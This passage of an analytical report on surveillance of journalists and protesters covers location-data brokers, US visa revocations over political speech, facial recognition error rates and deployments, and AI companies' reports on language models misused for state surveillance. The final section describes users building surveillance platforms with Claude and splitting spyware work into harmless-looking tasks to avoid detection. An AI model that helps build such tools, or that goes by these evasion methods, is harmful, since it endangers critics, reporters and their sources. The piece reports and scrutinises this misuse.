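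An officer looking for Dekker's source could begin at her home address, pick out the phone that stays there overnight and list the places it visits. The officer could then look for other phones that were in a café she visited at the same time as hers. Webloc has a tool for finding such connections, according to its 2022 release notes. Its users can also draw a boundary around a protest and list the phones inside it, which is bulk surveillance.

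The 2021 Salvadoran proposal advertised data from 500 million devices. A screenshot in it shows one man's phone in Abu Dhabi with 81 GPS positions over five days and another 110 positions from nearby Wi-Fi. Citizen Lab also cites a 2023 contract document that provides for three years of historical data. These figures come from sellers, who are likely to choose a phone with plenty of data for a screenshot.

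The data is often wrong. Joseph Cox of 404 Media, who has reported on the trade for years, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that it sometimes needs cleaning up before it is useful. Citizen Lab argues, in effect, that errors elsewhere in the data don't matter if the target's phone is in it. That is fair when an officer wants to know roughly where a known phone has been, but less convincing when the question is whether two people met, because one wrong position can make it look as if they did.

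Penlink told Citizen Lab that its suppliers obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive locations. But consent can mean little. The German journalist Ingo Dachwitz let a weather app use his location and later found his data in a broker's free sample, which surprised him even though he reports on this subject.

Someone who can buy advertisements may not need a broker. Researchers at the University of Washington showed in 2017 that a person who knows a phone's advertising identifier and the apps it uses can order an advertisement for that phone at a chosen place. If the advertisement appears, the buyer learns that the phone is there. Paul Vines, one of the researchers, said in late 2025 that this hadn't fundamentally changed.

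There are few documented attempts to use location data against a reporter. The New York Times traced a Washington Post journalist in 2019, but only to show that it could. A free sample of location data revealed the home and habits of Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist in exile in Berlin who had been followed and threatened. She fears that the Egyptian authorities used such data, but nobody has established that they did. In the clearest case, someone asked a person in the industry to track a reporter who had obtained embarrassing information about President Trump during his first term. That person told the Committee to Protect Journalists that they refused.

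### The US visa revocations

The State Department's review of foreign students' posts is unusually well documented because the plaintiffs in a lawsuit obtained internal files and questioned officials under oath. The department launched "Catch and Revoke" on 6 March 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. Officials told Axios that the effort included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts, as quoted in FlowingData's *AI system to revoke student visas*.

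Amnesty International (2025) reviewed documents on the monitoring tools that the American company Babel Street supplied to ICE and the border agency. It also examined ImmigrationOS, a platform from the data company Palantir, and found a "high risk" that Catch and Revoke would use such tools, which is a finding about capability rather than confirmed use. Palantir denied that its product powers the programme, according to Particle.news' *Amnesty International Accuses U.S. of Using AI to Monitor Migrants*. The dates give this denial some support, since Palantir received the $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS on 18 April 2025, after Secretary of State Marco Rubio had begun declaring students deportable in March.

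The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) sued in March 2025, and its *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) sets out what the trial established. Investigators at DHS received lists of suspected protesters. More than 5,000 names came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it considers hostile to Israel or antisemitic. A special team wrote reports on about 200 protesters, and the reports included unchecked accusations from third parties. Andre Watson, a senior DHS official, approved every referral that reached him and sent it to the State Department. Officials there decided whether to revoke a visa or, for permanent residents, whether to ask Rubio to declare the person deportable.

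One of those permanent residents was Mahmoud Khalil, a recent Columbia graduate who had helped lead protests. The report on him relied on Canary Mission's allegations. The memo to Rubio cited "social media and open-source articles", and agents then arrested him.

The largest source of names was therefore a website, and analysts worked through those names. The AI-assisted review that officials described to Axios may have produced other cases, but the trial findings on these arrests don't depend on it. The law firm Jackson Lewis' *‘Catch and Revoke’ Program Takes Off* gave an early count of about 300 revocations but does not specify how many began with an AI flag.

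John Armstrong, the senior consular official who assessed these cases, had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism. He testified that calling Israel an "apartheid state" could be a ground for deportation. Better software would not have fixed this main fault, because a program that searched for such statements with perfect accuracy would have found more people whose speech the Constitution protects.

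On 30 September 2025 Judge William Young held that the student deportation policy violated the First Amendment's free speech protections and the law on how agencies make decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* reports that he found officials had picked out a few people with pro-Palestinian views to frighten the rest, and had no plan to remove everyone who held those views.

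On 22 January 2026 the judge declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* describes this as an order to stop arresting and deporting its members. The association's appeal brief, which is more exact, says the judge did not grant the injunction it had requested. He imposed a "sanction" that would have let members quickly challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended it.

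A second court went further in a case brought by Stanford's student newspaper. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026) held on 28 August that the visa and deportation provisions themselves are unconstitutional when officials apply them to protected speech. Lawyers for both sides told that court they did not dispute Young's findings of fact, so the account of how officials chose these people is hard to dismiss as one-sided.

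Officials publicly defended the revocations as a matter of who may be a guest in the country, not free speech. They could also cite a statute that allows deportation over lawful statements if the secretary of state personally finds that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. Rubio relied on it for permanent residents. This is the government's best argument on the substance, but the California court rejected it.

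The car workers' union UAW and two other unions have challenged the monitoring itself in New York. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the State Department and DHS use AI to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for disfavoured views. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues in response that the unions identified no member facing a credible, imminent threat, and that Congress sent such disputes to the immigration courts. It adds that a State Department cable of 25 March 2025 allows visas to be revoked only on specific information about an individual, not on mere suspicion. That rule would be a safeguard if officers followed it, but it doesn't cover the permanent residents, whose cases went to Rubio.

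By late November 2026, both sides in the professors' case had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. In the unions' case, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused on 1 October to dismiss the claims, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group. His decision lets the case proceed but doesn't establish that the allegations about AI are true. The agencies' internal records could show what the software contributed, if the unions obtain them.

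### Monitoring of other critics in 2025 and 2026

The authorities also examined the views of people other than the students. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides on work permits and citizenship, announced in April 2025 that it would count antisemitic activity on social media against applicants. In August it extended its social media vetting to everyone seeking a benefit that it has discretion to refuse. The agency reported 12,502 individual checks in the 2025 fiscal year, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York repeats that figure. It does not show how many applicants were critics or lost a benefit because of a post. In September 2025 the State Department told consular officers to take "appropriate action" over foreigners' comments on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

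Another policy affected people who scrutinise technology companies. It required consular officers to search visa applicants' CVs and public profiles for work in content moderation, fact-checking or disinformation research, according to BizLegal Services' *Judge Halts Visa Denials Tied to Social Media Work* (2026). Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July 2026 after a coalition of technology researchers sued. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that the order was temporary and based on the coalition's likely success.

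There is less evidence about what ICE does with its own tools. In October 2025, DHS sought contractors for investigation and analysis to support ICE's operations. ICE also has a contract for Webloc, which it could use to list the phones at a protest outside one of its offices, but the contract doesn't show that it has done so. Freedom House found that federal agencies monitored activists in Minnesota, but this doesn't establish that they used Webloc. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation into purchases of Americans' location data by ICE and other agencies.

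### A news-alert service that also tells the police

A hypothetical company scans public posts for breaking news and sends alerts to subscribers, including Dekker's newspaper and the police. Both receive an alert about a crowd at the data centre site, which gets Dekker there in time. The protesters say the company is watching them for the police, while the company says it sells news.

An alert that a crowd has blocked a road, without names, is close to what an officer would hear on the radio. An alert service becomes surveillance when it helps the police follow particular people or groups. For example, it might let the police enter the name of a protest group and receive every post about it, or send alerts that identify the organisers and link to their accounts. Storing alerts so that an officer can later search them for one person would have the same effect, even if each alert was harmless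 when it was sent.

Alerts about a peaceful meeting planned for the following week, with no sign of danger, are hard to explain as emergency news. The posts were all public, but that doesn't rule out surveillance, because Tangles also works mainly with public posts and DHS used it to compile dossiers.

An investigator should ask for the police version of the product, the search terms officers entered, a sample of alerts and the rules on how long police keep them. If police receive only the anonymous alerts that newsrooms get and delete them within days, "surveillance" seems too strong a word. If officers searched for named groups, the word would be accurate whatever the company calls its product.

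### What phone settings can prevent

Dekker can refuse apps permission to track her on an iPhone, or delete the advertising identifier on an Android phone. This makes it harder for brokers to combine records from different apps and for an attacker to aim an infected advertisement at her. She can also deny location access to every app that doesn't need it. Citizen Lab concludes that Apple's restrictions have reduced the supply of location data, and that Google's have reduced it much less.

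Brokers have responded by concentrating on apps that need a location to work, such as those for weather, navigation, fitness and dating. If Dekker lets a weather app see her exact position, that app can still pass it on. Without GPS, a broker can usually estimate her city from her internet address. Mike Yeagley, a US military contractor who has worked with advertising data, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that apps still gather revealing information after users limit tracking. Google now offers a setting that it says reduces what advertising auctions reveal, but users have to switch it on.

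The settings also have no effect on Dekker's phone company records, her public posts, or data that brokers have already sold, which may go back three years. A new identifier gives only limited protection if the phone's location is still recorded, because a phone that spends every night at her address is still recognisably hers.

They also cover only her own phone. An officer can learn from a camera or a call record where Dekker was that afternoon and, if her source's phone still reports its position, look up which ministry employee was there too.

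## Judging facial recognition at protests

A protester who leaves her phone at home stays out of the location data, but a camera can still record her face. If the police can match it with a photograph they already hold, they can identify her.

### From an image to a possible match

Face recognition software finds a face in an image and turns it into a list of numbers, called a biometric template. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. The software compares the new template with those of people on a watchlist or in a larger database and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a set threshold, the software reports a possible match.

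*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment, describes how London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live cameras to check faces against a watchlist. After an alert, officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to act. If there is no alert, the system blurs the person's face on the officers' screens and immediately deletes the template made from it. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the video within 31 days.

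The Met's threshold for a match is at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. A score of 0.64 is a point on the software's own scale, not a 64% chance that the pictures show the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more people who are on the watchlist. A longer watchlist produces more wrong matches because every extra face is another possible lookalike. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the size of the watchlist.

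### Live scans, later searches and handheld checks

**Live scanning** checks everyone who walks past a camera. The main question is whether finding a few wanted people justifies checking a whole crowd.

**A later search** starts with a picture of someone the police want to identify, which may come from CCTV, a doorbell, a phone or social media. In Britain the software compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database and lists the most similar ones. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* explains that a trained operator then decides whether any of them match. What the person is suspected of matters most, because officers could search for a violent attacker or for everyone who held a banner. Protesters may never learn that a search took place. Statewatch's *England* (2026) notes that police routinely film demonstrations and may search the footage afterwards,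 so protesters could be identified even if there was no camera van on the day.

**A handheld check** begins when an officer photographs one person, and whether it is justified depends on whether the officer had good grounds to identify that person. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* presents it as a way to check an uncertain identity without arresting anyone. That benefits someone the police would otherwise have taken to a station, but not a bystander they would have left alone.

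### How many alerts are right

Suppose 50,000 people march past live cameras. Twenty of the marchers are on the watchlist, and the system correctly flags 18 of them. If its false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, it also flags about 50 of the other 49,980 marchers. Only 18 of the 68 alerts, or about 26%, are correct.

At a rate of 1 in 10,000 there are about 5 false alerts, and 18 of 23 alerts, or 78%, are right. The result also depends on how many wanted people turn up. If only two had joined the march and the system had caught both, 5 false alerts would mean that 2 of 7 alerts were right. Software that works well at a railway station with many wanted thieves may therefore do badly, at the same threshold, at a march with few wanted people.

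### Measured error rates

The Metropolitan Police's live system now does much better than either rate in the example. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, or roughly 1 in 300,000. At that rate, the police would expect about one false alert for every six marches of 50,000 people. The old objection that most alerts are wrong no longer applies to a live system this accurate.

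These are the force's own figures, and they don't measure how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. Measuring that requires a trial with volunteers whose identities the testers know. Britain's measurement institute ran one in 2023 on NeoFace, the NEC software family that the Met uses. At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the system recognised 89% of the people on the list who passed the cameras and wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 other people. ID Tech Wire reports that the trial produced one false positive at a threshold of 0.62 and none at 0.64.

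The same trial found significantly more false positives for black people than for white or Asian people at thresholds of 0.58 and below. A test with no errors can't show that the error rate is zero or equal between groups, so ID Tech Wire goes too far in concluding that a threshold of 0.64 completely removes the possibility of bias.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the field involved black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Checking that claim requires the ethnic mix of the crowds the Met scanned, and preferably of its watchlists too. If half the people scanned were black, chance alone would produce eight or more black people among ten false alerts about 5% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% of the time if a fifth were black.

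The differences were much larger in the software for later searches. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the system used with the Police National Database and measured, among other things, how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a candidate. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

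UK police forces knew their facial recognition system was biased. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using it after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. An investigator should therefore ask which threshold officers used, since a test at a stricter setting is little evidence of how the system performs at a looser one.

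Poor images add to the errors. A picture from a distant camera at night contains less detail than a custody photograph, and a face turned sideways may not match a front view of the same person. In the NeoFace trial, the system identified fewer black women at a threshold of 0.6, but the gap was no larger than the variation caused by the surroundings.

Some errors have nothing to do with picture quality. In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted the match but still detained and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The Met is right that none of its ten false alerts in the later period led to an arrest, but Thompson's case shows that people can be detained and threatened over a false alert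 without being arrested.

Human review also fails in later searches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail because of a wrong face match. Police should treat a match as a reason to look for other evidence, such as proof of where the person was that day.

### Masks and mask bans

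A mask mainly causes facial recognition software to miss people. In July 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on photographs with digitally added masks. Even the best algorithms failed to match about 5% of masked faces with another picture of the same person, compared with about 0.3% without masks. Many failed on 20% to 50%. Developers soon released versions that handled masks much better, so a surgical mask offers less protection now than those figures suggest.

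A mask also has to stay on to work. One photograph of a protester drinking water may be enough to identify them, and officers can use distinctive clothing to trace someone back through the footage to a moment when their face was bare.

Some governments ban masks at protests. Hong Kong banned them in October 2019, with a penalty of up to a year in prison, after months of demonstrations in which many people covered their faces. In England and Wales, police can already order people to remove face coverings in an area where a senior officer has authorised it. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it an offence to conceal one's identity at a protest in a designated area, with exceptions for health, religion and work.

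Supporters of mask bans argue that masks help violent people escape arrest. But a ban also applies to a nurse who fears for her job or an exile with family in their home country, even though neither has done anything the police need to investigate. Where police also scan faces, a ban removes the simplest lawful way to attend without being identified. An order limited to one place and a few hours, and based on evidence of expected violence, is much easier to defend than a general ban.

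### The police case, tested against the numbers

The Met argues that live scanning finds people the police are already looking for. It credits the system with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them over violence against women and girls. In August 2025, the system led to 61 arrests in two days at the Notting Hill Carnival, a huge street festival. Since the start of 2024, it has led to more than 2,100 arrests, and the police have charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. The Met also says the cameras save officers' time and that about 80% of Londoners support their use.

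| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 3,100 | 10 |
| Met, six-month Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 | 1 |
| Essex Police, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | About 18,800 | Not given |
| Rail police trial in London | Over 500,000 | 0 | No arrests | 1 |

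The Croydon figures come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) and Statewatch, which also repeats The Guardian's figures for Essex. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rail trial cost £320,000. For calendar year 2025, South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million faces, a rate close to the Met's own.

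Statewatch's figure of 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in early 2026 is probably too low, because the Met's running total of arrests rose from just over 1,400 in October 2025 to more than 2,100 by April 2026.

The system may be useful despite its low yield per face, because scanning a face takes a fraction of a second and catching one rapist may matter more than three thousand brief scans. But the difference between Croydon and the rail trial shows that results depend heavily on where the cameras are and who is on the watchlist, so a force shouldn't use Croydon's results to justify cameras elsewhere.

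It is harder to say how many of these people the police would have caught anyway. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% during the Croydon pilot from the same months a year earlier. This comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of extra officers or a general fall in crime. A better test would compare Croydon with similar town centres that had no cameras, and count the officer hours spent on each arrest.

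The Met also cites its April 2026 court victory as confirmation that it uses the technology "responsibly and with care". The judges decided only whether the Met's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and found that it didn't. They wrote that they were not concerned with the technology's merits. The claimants had not argued that scanning was disproportionate, and Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

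None of the deployments in the table was at a protest. Carnival, the nearest comparison, shows that the cameras can find wanted people in a dense crowd, but people don't reveal a political opinion by going to Carnival.

### Documented uses against protesters and reporters

**London.** On 16 May 2026 the Met used live facial recognition at a march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. It placed the cameras in Camden, in an area people going to the march were likely to use. The evidence is strong because the force announced the plan itself. Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026) describes an operation with about 4,000 officers on a day with two large demonstrations and a cup final. The Met's policy allows scanning at an event only if intelligence suggests a likely threat to public safety, and the force said it had such intelligence.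 Britain's biometrics commissioner warned that misidentifications could lead to lawsuits, according to Biometric Update's *UK watchdog warns of legal risks as London police deploy LFR*.

The London deployment was the Metropolitan Police's first use of facial recognition at a protest. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026) calls it the first use at a protest, but South Wales Police had scanned faces outside a Cardiff arms fair in March 2018 while Ed Bridges was protesting there. Bridges later challenged that deployment in court.

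In November 2026 the Met began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use their phones to photograph suspects without consent and search a million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), which summarises a report in The Independent. The mayor had disclosed the plan under questioning in February, when the Met's website still said the force didn't use the technology, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the budget is about £763,000 and that police still keep custody images of people who were never convicted, despite a 2012 court ruling. The police could therefore arrest someone at a march, release them without charge, and identify them at the next one.

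Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objects that people in Britain generally don't have to identify themselves to the police, and that the app gets around this. It also found that black and Asian people made up almost a quarter of those scanned with a similar app in South Wales, but only 7% of the population. That doesn't prove officers chose people because of their race, since the streets they patrolled may have had a different ethnic mix. But accurate software can still be used unfairly, because an officer chooses whom to photograph. There is no public evidence yet that the Met has used its app at a protest.

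US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which draws on government databases containing more than 1.2 billion face images, according to federal records cited in Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The article also reports that agents have used the images while detaining American protesters. Even if the software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, a search of all 1.2 billion images would produce about one wrong match.

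The evidence on how often agents use facial recognition against protesters is weaker. Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* reports that, according to activists in the Minneapolis area, agents told at least seven US citizens that they were being recorded with face recognition. Videos show agents telling people that their faces would go into a database. This is good evidence of what the agents said, but they could have said it just to scare people off. The ACLU of Wisconsin says that agents in Minneapolis and Chicago scanned peaceful protesters and legal observers, who attend protests to record what the police do.

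*Eyes Everywhere*, an article from Vanderbilt's law school, describes a January 2026 lawsuit in which Illinois and Chicago allege that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times. That figure covers all uses, and most may have nothing to do with protests. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, cites an internal assessment showing that people can't opt out and that the agency keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are citizens. DHS says it strictly limits access, use and retention.

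The clearest court finding is against **Russia**. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him. In Glukhin v Russia (2023) the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin couldn't prove directly that police had used face recognition, partly because Russian law didn't require officers to record its use. The European Court accepted that they had, since the government didn't deny it and gave no other explanation for how police identified him so fast. Beyond this case, a 2023 Reuters review of more than 2,000 court cases found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

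**Hungary** changed its law in March 2025 so that police could ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended, despite EU limits on police use of such systems. Attendees risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Budapest Pride went ahead in June with a very large crowd, and the police said afterwards that they would not penalise participants. The law alone does not prove that the police identified any marchers.

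An Iranian official said in September 2022 that the government planned to use face recognition on public transport to find women who broke the headscarf rules. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that the authorities had installed it at the gate of a Tehran university for the same purpose. Many Iranian women go unveiled in protest, so this is surveillance of dissent, but it doesn't show that police have used face recognition to identify people in a marching crowd.

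There is less evidence that facial recognition has been used against reporters. The best evidence is a 2021 tender from Henan province in China, which Reuters described that November. The police wanted to sort journalists into red, yellow and green categories and track them with 3,000 face recognition cameras. A company won the contract, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the system was running.

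### Why accuracy doesn't restore anonymity

With better software, the cameras near London Bridge might have distinguished Thompson from his brother, and the police would have had no reason to stop him. Greater accuracy answers the objection about wrongful arrest if officers also check each match properly. Statewatch, which campaigns against the technology, accepts that arguments based on inaccuracy will become less convincing.

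The objection about anonymity becomes stronger as the software improves. Suppose 300 people protest peacefully at the data centre site, and the ministry runs the footage through a flawless system with access to every driving licence photograph. It correctly identifies all 300, including an employee who was talking to Ruth Dekker. Nobody is wrongly arrested, but the ministry now knows who opposes its project and may have found Dekker's source. People who expect to be identified may stay at home.

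The best reply is the Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in Bridges's case, which held that scanning has a negligible effect on someone who isn't on the watchlist and whom the police don't stop. The court refused to add these effects together, because scanning thousands of people doesn't make the effect on each of them greater. If the system deletes a marcher's template within a second and no officer sees her name, it is hard to say that she has lost her anonymity.

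That reply is persuasive for live scanning with a short list of people wanted for serious crimes. It depends on the deletion, which the court called crucial, and on who is on the list. It doesn't apply when police keep a protester's scan for 15 years, or search their own film of a march to find out who was there. It also doesn't help an organiser whom the police have put on the watchlist because of her politics, since a more accurate system will find her more reliably.

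An editor or lawyer looking into a particular protest should ask for more than the error rate. The most useful records are the reasons for putting people on the watchlist, the log of later searches, including the suspected offence for each, and the deletion dates for the footage. If the log shows searches for people suspected only of attending, the police used the system to identify a crowd, even if it made few mistakes.

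## Reading the evidence that language models do surveillance analysts' work

The best direct evidence that language models do surveillance analysts' work comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. If the security service pastes Ruth Dekker's articles and the protesters' posts into a language model and asks who her source might be, this leaves no trace on her phone. But if the model runs on the computers of the company that made it, that company receives both the request and the answer.

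Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account, in a chapter on surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described fewer cases in several reports since February 2025.

### How a company makes such a report

An investigation often begins with an automatic alert or a tip. Nover explains in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* that OpenAI found one group because its members used ChatGPT to debug a monitoring tool, which set off the company's detection systems. Companies also share tips, and one from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account producing political propaganda in Kenya.

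Investigators can then read what the user typed and what the model wrote back. They compare this with account records, such as login times, and with public information to work out who the user is. Some users reveal their affiliation in conversation, as did the Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report, who hid their location but kept naming their own institutions. The company then bans the accounts, shares identifying details with other companies or the authorities where it sees a need, and publishes a selection of cases.

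These reports are most reliable on what the model did, because the company has a record of the conversation. They are less reliable on who the user was, and they seldom establish what happened next. In Dekker's case, the company could see that someone had pasted in her articles and received two names. It might infer from a ministry template that the user was an official, although a contractor could have had the same template. The conversation wouldn't show that the ministry later suspended her source.

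Users' own statements may also be unreliable. A contractor writing a sales pitch and an officer reporting to a superior both have reasons to exaggerate, and the AI company usually sees only what they write. Their claims are harder to check than claims about a propaganda campaign, which leaves public posts, because a list of surveillance targets normally stays inside the office that made it.

The reports also can't show how common this surveillance is. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. Companies can't count the users they fail to detect, or the people who run open-weight models, which anyone can download and use outside the maker's control.

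### Where Anthropic's summary goes further than its cases

Anthropic opens the surveillance chapter with a summary of trends, and parts of it go further than the case studies that follow.

| Subject | In the summary | In the case study |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious affairs office | Many teams of analysts reduced to one office, which produces thousands of investigations a month | One operator running four streams of work, with no monthly total and no earlier staffing |
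| Iranian analysis of social media | Hundreds of thousands of posts, and 39 accounts selected for monitoring | 155,216 tweets, and 39 accounts named |
| People flagged for "control" in China | Unspecified Chinese actors flagged them | A police academy student named ten people |
| Chinese manual on using AI | A sign that AI is becoming deeply integrated into state actors' daily work | One local bureau wrote up its own procedure |

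Anthropic may have left evidence for the larger claims out of the case studies, but the case studies are the safer source until it publishes that evidence. The larger claims have already spread to Axios, where Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, repeats the figure of thousands of investigations a month and attributes the choice of targets for "control" to the Chinese government. Her article draws on the report and an interview with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, so it isn't an independent source for either claim.

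### Building surveillance systems

The largest system in the report is in Mali. According to Anthropic, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. The number of people covered is probably lower, since some own more than one card.

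Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Its functions include flagging people who use encryption, inferring secret meetings and recognising the same voice on different SIM cards. A reporter who buys a new SIM card to protect a source might therefore gain little from it.

Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around this requirement. One component generates an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and by default it doesn't require the officer to provide a warrant. This is strong evidence of the platform's purpose, because somebody had to decide to leave the check out.

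Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether Claude wrote any dossiers itself. According to the summary, Claude only designed the software, but according to the case study, the consultant "directed Claude to generate intelligence dossiers" on any number the service chose. The finished platform runs on local models, so Claude probably wrote the dossier software and another model writes the dossiers. If so, the Mali case is good evidence that a language model can do the work of a team of programmers, but weaker evidence that one can do analysts' work, because Anthropic couldn't observe the local model running.

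Anthropic says that the platform is in use locally and that banning the consultant's account didn't stop it. The company doesn't name anyone the service has tracked or say how much of the country's phone traffic the platform actually handles. The three mobile operators may know, because the platform needs data from their networks. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures. Their findings show how dangerous such a platform could be, but not that it was used in those cases.

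Two Iranian units also used Claude to write software. Anthropic links them with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit, based in Qom, built a Firefox extension that looked like a tool for prayer times but collected the identities of social media users. The unit also built software to identify the people behind messenger accounts and phone numbers. A member of the unit used the extension to collect identities in bulk, so it was more than a prototype.

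The other unit built the screens for Arman, a case-management system that both units fed. A person's file in Arman lists their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab for "action". The organisation behind this unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them were critics or how many of the files involved Claude.

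Companies probably miss much of this building work, because a case-management system's screens look much the same whether it tracks burglaries or dissidents. Another Iranian user, who was building spyware and fake login pages, split the project into web development tasks that each looked harmless.

### Reading posts in bulk

The unit that worked on Arman's screens also analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition and diaspora. Anthropic describes this as social-network analysis, which usually means counting who follows, replies to or reposts whom. An ordinary program can do that, so Claude may not have read every tweet. Claude did read some posts, because the unit gave it a large number of them and asked it to assess opposition sentiment.

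Counting links mostly finds accounts that are already prominent, but a model that reads every post can also find an unknown person who has criticised the government once. Anthropic doesn't report what the unit did with the 39 names.

A commercial pilot gives a clearer example of a model reading posts. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, probably for Arabic-speaking customers. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a private intelligence vendor, or someone acting for it. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time, and Claude returned each writer's location, political leaning and social group (such as clerical, military or diaspora), with a confidence rating.

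Anthropic reports no test of how often Claude was right, and a confidence rating isn't a measured error rate. Claude could easily put someone in the wrong group if they mocked the government by pretending to praise it. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the later stages of surveillance had reached real targets. It also found more than 255 invented accounts, which may have been a stock of fake profiles for later use.

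The S2T case has the best outside support of any in the chapter. *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023), an investigation for the journalism network Forbidden Stories, describes a 93-page brochure found among leaked Colombian military files. The brochure shows customers how to choose targets from a "database of known activists", approach them through fake accounts and send them links that install spyware. Its sample report profiles a former journalist at an Israeli news site. The reporters traced the brochure to S2T by matching its graphics and technical terms with the company's website. S2T didn't respond to their questions.

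The brochure makes Anthropic's report more believable because it shows S2T offering a similar product at least four years earlier. It doesn't prove who was behind the banned account. Anthropic writes that its findings "independently corroborate" the investigation, but if its analysts used the brochure to recognise S2T's work, the two sources aren't fully independent. Rueckert also used trade data to identify a probable S2T customer, a Bangladeshi military intelligence agency, but did not identify the people it watched.

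Groups outside government also sort people in this way. Anthropic's chapter on influence operations describes a network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its members collected data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Evidently, both a government and groups opposed to it can keep files on its critics.

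### Doing the office routine

The Chinese cases involve less data and more paperwork. One system processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity and turned them into briefings for officials. Anthropic believes with medium confidence that a contractor ran it for government clients. One person could read that many articles. Claude contributed by rewriting them in approved language and formatting every briefing correctly. For example, it changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put scare quotes around "human rights violations".

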